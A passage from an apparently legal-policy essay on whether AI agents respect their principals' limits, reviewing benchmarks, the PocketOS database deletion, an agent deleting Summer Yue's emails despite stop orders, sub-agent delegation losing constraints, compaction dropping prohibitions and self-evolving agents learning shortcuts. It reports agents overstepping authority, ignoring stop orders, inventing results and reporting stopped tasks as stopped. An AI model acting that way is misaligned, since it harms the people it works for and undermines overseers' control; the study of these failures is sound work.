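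The harness had more effect than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the work, finishing 74.8% of tasks across the three models that all four products ran, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code. The planning harness in Cao and colleagues' test, by contrast, had a low rate because it failed at the work.

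Instructions also affected how often agents overstepped. In a separate set of 76 tasks, Qu and colleagues compared prompts that stated what the agent was allowed to do with the same prompts without that statement. Removing the statement raised one model's rate in Claude Code from 0% to 17.1%, and the two other models showed similar increases. Benchmarks that state the limits may therefore make agents look safer than they are with ordinary users, who rarely state them. But the effect may be smaller in general, because the first model's increase was only 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied other features of the tasks.

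A follow-up by largely the same team makes it difficult to recommend any one harness. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of harness and model, and the harness again explained more of the variation than the model did, 56% compared with 21%. But this time the worst combination was OpenHands with GLM-5, which overstepped in 57.2% of runs. The models were different, and the scoring now counted any file an agent added or deleted without being asked. The overall rate of 19.5% is close to Zhang and colleagues' 19.2% only by coincidence, because the new method deliberately concentrated on the kinds of task that had already produced failures.

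Zhang and colleagues found hardly any difference between harnesses, whose average rates ranged from 18.1% to 19.7%. They gave agents in every harness a way to ask the user, which may have removed an advantage that OpenHands had in the first coding study.

### Looking before checking

An agent can also overstep while trying to find out what it is allowed to do. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy lets it open the recipient's confidential bank record only after somebody has verified the recipient. An agent that opens the policy and the bank record together correctly refuses to pay when it learns that nobody has verified the recipient, but by then it has already read a record it had no right to see.

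Zhao and Lin built 100 tasks, each in two versions. Both versions contained the same request, but the business records authorised it in only one. To pass, an agent had to do the work when it was authorised and avoid any violation when it was not. The best of 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the time.

The agents committed 1,115 violations in the unauthorised versions. In 78.3% of these, the agent read protected information before checking the condition for reading it. In another 12.4%, it took an action, such as changing or disclosing a record, without enough evidence. In the remaining 9.3%, it had found the evidence it needed but made the wrong decision. These shares depend on the choice of tasks, 42 of which restricted what the agent could read. In an earlier group of tasks with no such restrictions, none of the violations were premature reads.

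Some of these results support the optimists. GPT 6 Astra committed violations in about 23% of the unauthorised versions, and its successor, GPT 6.2 Astra, in 7.7%. The newer model also completed more of the authorised work, 66.8%, up from 53.4%, so it was not just refusing more often. But Gemini 4 Neon, which tied with GPT 6.2 Astra for first place, read protected records too early in 34.3% of unauthorised versions. It never went on to take a forbidden action, and it completed 91.7% of the authorised work.

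In a separate experiment, Zhao and Lin added a short checklist to the request, naming the conditions to confirm but not revealing whether they were met. On 12 tasks with restricted records, the four models passed between 31% and 86% of the time without the checklist and at least 97% of the time with it. The models could apply a rule once they knew it mattered, but without the checklist they often failed to look for it. The experiment was small, and whoever writes the checklist must already know which conditions apply.

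### What each study counts as an overstep

The studies' rates are not comparable because they measure different things.

| Study | What counts | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | An action that the designers listed as forbidden for that task, harmful or not | 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, by configuration |
| Cao and colleagues | Use of a tool in a way that the designers listed as an unauthorised shortcut | 3% to 61% of runs, by model |
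| Qu and colleagues, first coding study | An unauthorised action that changes something or reads information marked as sensitive | 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, by harness and model |
| Zhao and Lin | A read or action whose required condition is false | 7.7% to 61.9% of unauthorised versions, by model |

Suppose the laptop firm lets its agent open a confidential budget only after the finance director has approved the purchase. The agent opens the budget first and then finds the approval. Zhao and Lin would not count this as overstepping, because the approval existed, although a strict employer would object that the agent didn't know that when it opened the budget. If the approval were missing, they would count the read even if the agent then cancelled the order. Qu and colleagues would count an unauthorised read only if they had marked the budget as sensitive. For Zhang and colleagues and for Cao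 and colleagues, it would depend on whether the designers had listed that read.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which relies on lists, may understate overstepping by highly capable models, because these models can find unauthorised routes that nobody thought to list. The method could therefore hide a tendency for more capable agents to overstep more.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

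An incident in April 2026 shows how an agent can find such a route. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the company was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when a login credential did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

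The agent searched for a way to do this and found an access token in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the live database in nine seconds. The backups disappeared too, so PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. Customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane demanded an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands, but the quoted rule covers only git, a program for managing versions of code. The limit it crossed was therefore mainly implied. Permission to do routine work in a test environment does not include destroying storage with a credential meant for something else. The deletion was unauthorised, and if the agent's explanation is accurate,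 it was also a mistake, because the agent was wrong about what the command would affect.

The deletion was possible because the token, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains, gave access to everything in the account. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that nothing had warned him. Abdelwahab, replying for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process did not make it obvious which one to choose. Railway's website also let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, while a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to those commands (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Both Crane and Railway said that the data was eventually restored, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes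 haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

Crane expected vendors to tell him he should have used a better model, and answered that he was already using the best one on the market. A single incident cannot show that more capable models overstep more often. But a less capable agent might have stopped at the credential problem, without finding the token or writing a command that worked. The agent's ability made this overstep more dangerous because the agent also had access to far more than it needed.

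### What this means for the four views

The differences between harnesses support the case for binding users to whatever their software does. If the same model can overstep in 27.7% of runs in one harness and 1.1% in another, users can reduce the risk, and making them pay gives them a reason to. However, OpenHands went from having the lowest rates in one study to being in the worst combination in the next, so buyers cannot rely on a published ranking and would have to test an agent on their own work. Their losses will also depend on the total number of oversteps, so a firm that adds tasks faster than its agent improves will pay more each year.

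The PocketOS agent and many of those in the benchmarks crossed limits that nobody had written into the instruction. Agency law covers such cases through implied authority, and a judge would easily find that a request for a follow-up email does not authorise a search of the manager's mailbox. But the search creates no contract with an outsider, and neither do most of the violations that Zhao and Lin counted, so apparent authority may not apply. That leaves the duty an agent owes its principal, and software cannot pay damages for breaching it.

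These experiments seem to strengthen Kolt's doubts about relying on agency law alone. The checklist result fits his argument that incentives do not cure incompetence, because the models would not have learned from a threat of punishment which record to check first.

This evidence most strengthens the case for enforcing limits through the surrounding systems. A token restricted to web domains would have stopped the PocketOS deletion however capable the model was, and a system that holds both the bank record and the verification result can refuse to open the record until it has checked the result. Zhao and Lin conclude that business systems must continue to enforce authorisation. Such enforcement works less well when a forbidden action looks like a permitted one, as with the forum post that gave away a user's code.

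Settling the dispute would take a different kind of study. Researchers could draw a random sample of the tasks people actually delegate, ask each user beforehand what the agent may do, and have someone review the complete record afterwards for oversteps nobody predicted. They would give the same tasks to an older and a newer model, each with a small and a large set of tools. If the newer model overstepped less with both sets, the optimists would be right about ability. If the larger set raised the rate for both models, the pessimists would be right about permission. Both results could easily occur together. To find out whether the total is rising, the researchers would also have to follow the users for several months and record how many more tasks they delegate as the agents improve and how much harm each overstep does them.

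## Do limits survive when agents delegate to other agents?

In most of the studies of overstepping described so far, one agent received the whole instruction. Many products now let an agent delegate parts of the job to sub-agents, which can work in parallel or specialise. In variant C of the laptop order, the price limit is lost through this delegation.

### What happens at a handover

*MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, describes the usual arrangement, in which a main agent splits up a task and starts sub-agents, each with its own context window, prompt and short list of tools. The sub-agents then return their results to the main agent. A limit can fail at any point in this process.

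To delegate a task, the main agent first writes a new instruction. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, Codex lets the model decide when to start a sub-agent and what to assign it. The model might write "order 100 business laptops by the 31st" and leave out the price, because the sentence looks complete without it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) documents a similar omission. A main agent was building a program to review contracts, and its prompt stated that each file's contents would arrive under the name "file_data". The main agent did not pass this on to the sub-agent writing the code. The sub-agent guessed three other names, so the finished program never received the contract.

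The sub-agent may also receive little or none of the earlier conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a fresh sub-agent does not receive its parent's conversation, while a "fork" receives all of it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A fork of the laptop agent would have the price limit in its context, but also any of the parent's misreadings, which makes it a poor choice for checking the parent's work.

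Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents and found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions, even if their task needs far fewer. OpenCode, another coding agent, passes down only the parent's explicit prohibitions, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). A sub-agent would therefore inherit a ban on refunds, but its own settings might grant it a permission that the parent simply never had.

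*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a July 2026 case that shows the danger of broad permissions. A user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the user's files, access that the request had never authorised.

Finally, the main agent accepts the sub-agent's result, which in OpenCode is only the final text, without the steps that led to it. If the sub-agent ran in the background, the harness inserts that text as an artificial user message. A sentence such as "purchase approved, proceed to payment" could therefore reach the main agent in the same form as an instruction from the firm.

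Agents may also accept false results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by Australia's industry department, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared files and a group chat. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

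### The odds over four handovers and ten

Suppose each handover keeps the price limit with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that the limit survives *n* handovers is 0.95ⁿ:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A limit with a 95% chance of surviving each handover would be lost in about four out of ten chains with ten handovers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* assumes that 97% of the principal's intent survives each step, and calculates that a chain of five agents loses 14.1% of it and a chain of ten loses 26.3%.

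Real handovers are probably not independent. The same model often writes every instruction, so if it drops a phrase once, it may well drop it again. In the extreme case, if every agent dropped the wording of one limit in 20 and always kept the rest, 95% of limits would survive a chain of any length. The formula would then overstate the danger of long chains, but a firm that reused the dropped wording would lose its limit on every order.

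Some handovers are riskier than others. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, more than 70% of losses happened at the first handover, even in hierarchies three levels deep. If the risks were equal and independent, each of three handovers would account for about a third of losses.

Checking the final order against the firm's original instruction makes it much less likely that a lost limit will go unnoticed. If a program does this and catches 90% of the cases in which the limit has disappeared, the chance of an order going out with no working limit after ten handovers falls from about 40% to 4%. Comparing each instruction only with the one before it is much less useful, because once the limit has been dropped, later agents receive instructions that no longer contain it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that an agent that monitors others may itself need a monitor, and recommends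 that at least one agent in the chain check against an independent source.

### One agent, eight peers or a hierarchy

Xu and colleagues varied the number of agents and their arrangement. They wrote 600 office tasks, each including actions that the agents were not to take until the user approved them. In one, the agents had to prepare a batch of supplier payments but not issue them. The agents had the tools to take the actions that needed approval, and nobody attacked the agents or tried to mislead them.

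A single agent did the whole task in one condition. In others, two to eight peers passed work among themselves, or supervisors passed it down to workers who used the tools. These are the averages for five models, with no added safeguards:

| Arrangement | Completed the required work | Took a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Two peers | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Eight peers | 85.7% | 0.6% |
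| One level of supervision, two workers | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels, four workers | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels, eight workers | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The number of agents can't be the main cause of overstepping, because eight peers overstepped far less than a hierarchy with eight workers. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to supervisors restating the user's request before it reaches any agent with tools. The third level of supervision seems particularly hard to justify, since it raised completion by half a point and overstepping by eight points.

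But restating the request explains only part of the result. In three-level hierarchies running Qwen3.7 Plus, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the AI model that judged their messages found a missing or weakened limit in only 1.3%. In most of the tasks where agents overstepped, then, the limit apparently reached the worker, which acted anyway. Deeper hierarchies also had more agents, handovers and tool calls, and so more opportunities to overstep. Xu and colleagues say they cannot separate these effects.

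GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. Its teams lost or weakened the limit in 44.7% of runs but almost never took a reserved action. When Sol led workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the hierarchies took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for all-Sol hierarchies and about 9% for all-Nano ones. A firm trying to save money might well choose this combination, and testing each model separately would not have revealed the problem.

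The single agent's 0.4% is far below the 43% to 61% that Cao and colleagues found for highly capable models. Xu and colleagues' users stated plainly which actions not to take, whereas much of the overstepping in Cao and colleagues' benchmark was collecting too much data early on. Hierarchies therefore did badly with plainly stated limits, which a single agent handles well.

### Requirements that turn into advice

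A constraint can remain in a prompt or summary but no longer govern the action that matters, which *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls "constraint drift".

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how approval requirements weaken when one model hands work to another. In each of 1,296 runs, a reviewing model correctly noticed that an action lacked approval, a handover note passed on the work, and a second model chose what to do. When the note stated the requirement directly, the second model never took the forbidden action. When the note left the approval for the next agent to sort out, the requirement lost its force in 76.7% of notes, and the second model took the forbidden action in 60.8% of runs. One note described a missing security review as a "formality".

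Sun and colleagues designed the conditions to put pressure on the requirement, and they told the second model to treat the note as authoritative and mere caveats as non-binding. These rates therefore don't estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

With one set of damaged notes, the second model took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers restored four facts to the notes: that the agent must stop, what was missing, who could approve it and what to do instead. Telling the second model to check for authorisation reduced the rate to 1.6%, but left the notes damaged for any later agent that relied on them.

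In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%. The laptop firm might therefore do better with "do not order above $1,000" than with "the budget is $1,000".

### Coordinators that catch mistakes

Supervision looks better in a study of ordinary errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving each the same computing budget. On average, single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, teams whose members worked separately with no one comparing their results succeeded on 37.0%, and teams with a coordinator succeeded on 46.3%. The coordinator made up for most of the loss from splitting the work, but on average gave no advantage over a single agent.

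These averages combine very different results. Coordinated teams did 80.8% better than single agents at financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions at once. They did 50.3% worse at a planning game in which each step depended on the last. Adding agents also had diminishing returns. One model did best in teams of seven and worse in teams of nine.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams without coordination and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, not the number of failed tasks. By Kim and colleagues' measure of failed tasks, the increase was only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold.

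The two experiments are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted mistakes, while Xu and colleagues counted excesses of authority. A coordinator that compares two sub-agents' results can notice that they disagree about a laptop's specifications. But when it writes the sub-agents' instructions, nobody may be checking them against the firm's. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

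### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may agree on common rules, or agents may meet with no common authority. Reid and colleagues also describe two failures of authorisation that can occur even inside one organisation and still matter when agents work across several.

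One problem is that sub-agents keep running after someone stops the agent that started them. Suppose the laptop firm cancels its purchase on the 20th and shuts down the purchasing agent, but a sub-agent is still comparing suppliers and places the order on the 21st. The firm would probably have to pay under both the tool view and the law of agency.

Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an agent should also stop all its sub-agents, and that sub-agents should expire after a fixed time in case the stop signal fails. The time limit is sensible because Li and colleagues found that a coding agent could report a background task as stopped while the process was still running.

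The other failure occurs when an agent takes another agent's output as proof of authorisation. A research sub-agent that cannot spend money might tell a payment agent, "The firm has chosen this supplier, so pay the deposit." The payment agent, which can spend money, treats the message as an approved instruction, although nobody at the firm has approved anything. This is the confused deputy problem again, but without an attacker. Reid and colleagues think language models are especially prone to it because they generally aren't trained to question the authority behind an instruction. They recommend checking for current authorisation at every sensitive action, particularly after a handover or delay. They do not estimate how often either failure happens.

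### Consent to the sub-agent

Under the Restatement, an agent may delegate only if it has authority to do so. A firm that installs a harness that routinely starts sub-agents has probably given it that authority. But the firm's staff may not know when delegation happens, because Claude Code can start a fork on its own by default. Consent is also harder to infer when an outside company's agent reads the firm's confidential budget.

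Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that some tasks should not be delegated because the principal never agreed to share the information they involve. A human agent may recognise such a task, but software may not without clear instructions. Gabison and Xian also note that a principal who carelessly chose the first agent may be liable to an injured outsider for negligent selection, but once that agent chooses other agents, the claim is more likely to be negligent supervision. Xu and colleagues' results with mixed teams suggest that reasonable supervision might include testing the combination of models that the firm actually uses.

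### Reconstructing the chain

Such claims depend on someone being able to find out what happened. Reid and colleagues describe three obstacles. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because several reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. If agents share a login, investigators may also not be able to tell whom an agent was acting for.

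*AppSci-Bench* sorts failures into three groups that are useful for classifying a lost limit. Either the main agent never obtained the information, or it had the information but didn't pass it on, or the sub-agent received it and still got the work wrong. Variant C belongs in the second group.

The log that would show this should be kept where the agents can't edit it. All three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as a message from the user. Under the tool view, the supplier can win without the log, but the firm would need it to recover the overspend from whoever provided the first agent.

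### Narrowed permissions and missing limits

Xu and colleagues also compared two technical defences. In the first, a separate agent read the user's original request and wrote a rule for each tool. The working agents had no control over these rules, and the system checked every action against them. In the second, the rules passed from agent to agent down the chain, and each agent could narrow them but not widen them.

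Checking against the original request reduced reserved actions for every set of models and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing the rules down the chain eliminated reserved actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the required actions that agents attempted and lowered completion by as much as 36.3 points. The delegating agents could not predict what the agents below them would need, so they restricted those agents too much.

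This is a warning about letting agents decide how far to narrow permissions. Muruaga's design leaves the narrowing to the gateway, so the warning does not refute it. However, an administrator can also define a role too narrowly.

The result for the original request also has a weakness. Whenever the system asked for confirmation in the main test, a simulated user agreed, and the approved actions did not count as violations. The protection therefore depends partly on real users saying no, which participants in Yan's experiment often failed to do.

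In variant C, narrowed credentials protect the price limit, but they don't protect a requirement that nobody turned into a rule. Suppose the firm's first message also said that the laptops must run its accounting software. The gateway would still accept an order for laptops that can't run it. A program that rereads the original message might catch the problem if it interprets the requirement correctly and can check the laptops' specifications.

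Reid and colleagues suggest that agents use forms instead of free text when they hand tasks to each other. In their example, an assistant sends a booking agent a free-text request for a flight without giving the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is leaving from head office and books the wrong flight. If the request were a form, the agent would find the airport field empty and ask. A "must run" field could protect the laptop firm in the same way, but only if someone thought to include it.

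## Do limits survive when agents learn and remember?

A limit can also disappear when one agent does all the work, because the agent may change after the firm instructs it, even if its surroundings stay the same. Suppose the laptop firm approves $1,150 per laptop once, in March, because new staff start on Monday. By June, that approval could have become a standing permission in several ways. The agent may have saved a note that the firm accepts $1,150, without the reason. Praise for quick orders may have taught it to prefer speed to savings. It may reuse the March order as a template, with the higher price still filled in. A developer may have retrained the model on past orders, including the March one. Or the harness may have summarised a long session and kept the approval but left out that it covered a single order.

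Only retraining changes the language model. The other changes usually affect the text the model receives, so somebody could in principle read that text and find the error.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks in a test inbox (Goldman, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, 2026), but in her real inbox the agent began deleting messages. Yue told it several times to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

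Yue, whom Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, said her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, the step in which a harness replaces a long history with a summary. She believed her instruction was lost in that step, but she wasn't sure that was the only cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop. That order ended any authority it had to delete emails, even if it had no record of her first message.

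Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, rebuilt the case with a different inbox and ran it 100 times. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted user told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the instruction was missing from the summary.

This makes Yue's explanation plausible, but losing the instruction did not always lead to deletions. The instruction was lost during summarization in 75 sessions, and in 47 of them the agent still deleted nothing. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one summary, the job had also changed from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam email, which may be why a reminder only partly helped.

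### What summaries leave out

A harness summarises a session so that the agent can continue the job, but the summary can leave out prohibitions, since the agent can usually continue without them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 constraints that users gave coding agents in 44 real sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a requirement by rereading the program it has written, whereas "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation. Similarly, a draft order shows that the firm wants 100 laptops, but not that it will pay at most $1,000 for each.

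Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses: summaries kept only 17% of constraints on average. But they inserted each constraint into a history of about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), often spliced together from unrelated conversations. Salle and colleagues' overall figure of 81% is probably closer to the rate in ordinary coding work.

Agents lose more rules over a long job because each summary builds on the previous one. In another experiment, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two. The number of missing rules per summary ranged from 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. But the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

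In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested nine rules, including a ban on purchases above $100 that is very similar to the laptop limit. None of the seven models broke a rule while it was in view. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of runs, and violations of the spending limit rose by 43 percentage points. In a check on five of the models, none broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke 38% of those it had dropped.

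Violations rose by 50 points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Models learn many general norms in training, but they get a firm's price limit only from the text they are given. The limits that define an agent's actual authority are therefore the most likely to be lost in a summary. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, and longer ones preserved more of the rules.

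A summary can also add a permission that the user never gave. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reply to a friend with the film titles the friend requested. The summary lists the next step as sending the list of films, and the agent sends every title it found. After compaction, the agent cannot tell the summarising model's plans from the user's requests. If the laptop firm had asked only for quotes, a summary that listed placing the order as the next step would do more damage than one that omitted the price limit.

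### What agents learn from success

Some agents save a short lesson after each task and retrieve the most relevant lessons for later ones. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect lessons from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of these requests than they had before collecting the lessons. On one web-browsing test, the share GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 17% to 23%.

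The extra length of the prompt does not explain the whole increase. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o's rate rose to 51% with the lessons, but only to 38% when Zhao and colleagues replaced them with other text of the same length. The lessons described how to finish tasks and contained little about when to stop. However, the experiment used requests that almost any principal would want an agent to refuse, so the results are only indirect evidence about limits like the firm's.

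An experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on authority. A simulated customer service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then gave a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60, its behaviour had suddenly become much worse. The agent had turned one exception into a general preference for refunds, based on approval from a customer rather than from the business whose money it was giving away.

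Shao and colleagues also prepared 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with memories that linked a shortcut to past success. Several leading models of 2025 took actions that harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of the cases. Without the memories, none of the models did. The researchers designed the cases to encourage the shortcut, so the figure does not measure how often such harm occurs in everyday use.

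Saved procedures cause a similar problem because the agent may reuse one where its original assumptions no longer hold. In one example, an agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient. Shao and colleagues also tested software that repeatedly revised an agent's procedure for harmless coding tasks and kept the version that performed best. The agent refused 36.3% of harmful coding requests with the original procedure and only 5.6% with the revised one. Under the revised procedure, it generated several answers and tended to choose the most detailed, which could be the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

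Retraining can remove a prohibition without leaving any text to inspect. One computer-using agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites after it was trained on tasks it had generated itself. Another model gave safe answers 59.5% of the time after self-training, and a further round of safety training raised the rate only to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. If a laptop firm's provider retrained the model, the firm would have to test the agent again to find out whether it still treated the price limit the same way.

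### When permission changes partway through

In these experiments, the agent changed while its authority stayed the same. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead changed what agents were allowed to do partway through a job. Each agent worked for one person but dealt with several groups that shared files and messages. In 96 of the 208 scenarios, the agent received a trusted notice that somebody had joined or left, a role had changed, or groups had altered how they worked together. In one, Liam leaves a budget team, then tells Maya's agent that she approved sharing her private financial details with him.

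Across 13 combinations of harness and model, Chen and colleagues classified 795 failures after such changes:

| What the agent did | Share of failures | A similar failure at the laptop firm |
|---|---|---|
| Carried old work past the change | 29.9% | Submits an order it drafted before the firm cancelled the purchase |
| Read a wider permission as blanket access | 25.5% | Gains access to the hardware budget and shares it with suppliers |
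| Trusted restricted content from a familiar source | 25.2% | Copies a confidential price from a colleague's file into a supplier email |
| Ignored a withdrawal | 19.4% | Keeps sending plans to a contractor who has left |

These percentages are shares of all failures, not failure rates. Every scenario also included someone or something pushing the agent to reveal protected information, so the agents faced more pressure than Yue's did. When permissions changed, four of the six OpenClaw combinations disclosed protected information more often than when permissions stayed fixed, but five of the six that used Hermes, another harness, did so less often.

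Adding an instruction to respect each group's boundaries had mixed results. With the same DeepSeek model, it cut disclosures from 82.7% to 58.7% in OpenClaw but left them at 96.2% in Hermes.

### What the firm communicated and what the agent learned

Actual authority depends on what the principal communicated, so a price limit should still apply if the agent's summary drops it. The firm set the limit and never withdrew it, and a human broker who forgot it would gain no extra authority.

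Actual authority also depends on how the agent reasonably understood the firm, and after compaction a reasonable reader of the agent's prompt would see no limit and might think $1,150 was acceptable. It is better to judge authority by the firm's original instruction, because the summary is the software's own account of its authority, and an agent can't enlarge its authority by misdescribing it. The firm's choice of a harness that summarises may be a good reason to make the firm pay, but it doesn't show that the firm allowed the purchase.

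Learned preferences are harder to judge because a principal can also communicate through conduct. Suppose the finance director reads three invoices at $1,050 per laptop and pays them without comment. A human buyer might reasonably conclude that the limit is flexible, and software that learned the same thing could be right. If the firm paid the invoices without anyone reading them, that conclusion would have much less support. But the supplier would see three paid invoices in either case and could reasonably believe that a fourth order was authorised, so the firm could be bound by that order even if it didn't know its agent had learned to exceed the limit.

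In the refund experiment, the customer's rating could not widen the agent's authority, because only the business could do that. However, a business that tells its agent to maximise ratings may find it hard to argue that it had plainly forbidden generous refunds. A customer who accepted an ordinary-looking refund would probably have a good claim to keep it.

The law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. If courts extended this rule to software, a firm might count as knowing the lessons in its agent's memory file even if no employee had ever opened it, which could make the firm's position worse. Firms would then have a reason to read those files, but if an agent learned through retraining instead, there would be no file to read.

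### Learning the principal's limits

Memory can also preserve a limit. After Yue complained, her agent told her that it had saved a rule requiring it to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that a rule in OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction, while an instruction in the chat may not. If Yue's explanation is right, saving the rule in that file at the start might have prevented the deletions.

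Good evidence supports storing limits separately. Wang and colleagues built a program that picks out a user's constraints and attaches them to each summary. The program preserved over 90% of the constraints, and the models then chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of test questions. When Chen restored the original rule after every compaction, violations fell from 30% to zero.

The evidence that agents can learn limits from experience is weaker. When Zhao and colleagues let agents remember refusing harmful requests, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. An agent that buys laptops for a firm might start turning down purchases the firm would approve if it remembers several rejected orders. Telling an agent to treat its memories as reference material, not as rules, also helped only partly in Shao and colleagues' tests. One coding agent refused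 99.4% of harmful requests before it built up memories and 54.4% afterwards. The instruction raised that to only 66.9%.

A saved limit can also go out of date. If the firm raises its maximum to $1,200 in July, an agent that still remembers the old limit will reject laptops the firm now wants. If the firm lowers the maximum to $900, the old limit will let the agent overspend. A gateway that reads the current limit from the firm's records would handle both changes, whatever the agent remembers.

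## Do limits survive when agents move to less controlled environments?

An agent can remember its instructions and still go wrong by following them in a setting its principal did not have in mind. Suppose the laptop firm tests its agent on a copy of a supplier's website that doesn't place real orders, and tells it to order freely. An engineer later connects the agent to the real site but forgets to withdraw that instruction. The agent orders 100 laptops at $950 each, as it did many times during testing, and the firm owes $95,000.

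The firm gave permission to order freely only because it assumed the orders would have no effect. Principals rarely state such assumptions, since both sides usually know where the work will happen. A human buyer would notice the move to the real site and understand that the permission had ended, but software may not detect the change. The instruction in its prompt is the same in both places.

### From private networks to the open web

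Principals who used early commercial software had little reason to think about where it would act. In electronic data interchange, which large companies adopted in the 1970s and 1980s, one firm's computer sent orders or invoices to another's in a fixed format. The two firms usually knew each other and agreed beforehand which messages they would accept and what each one meant. A program that could send only purchase orders to one supplier over a private network had few opportunities to act in the wrong place.

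In the 1990s, researchers and companies tried to build mobile agents, programs that would travel across a network and run on other people's computers. An agent could damage the computer it visited, and the owner of that computer could read or alter the agent. In Telescript, a programming language that General Magic introduced in 1994, each agent carried the identity of whoever it represented, which it could not hide or forge, and a permit that limited such things as its lifespan and spending. The owner of the destination computer could turn the agent away or tighten the permit. Mobile agents never became common.

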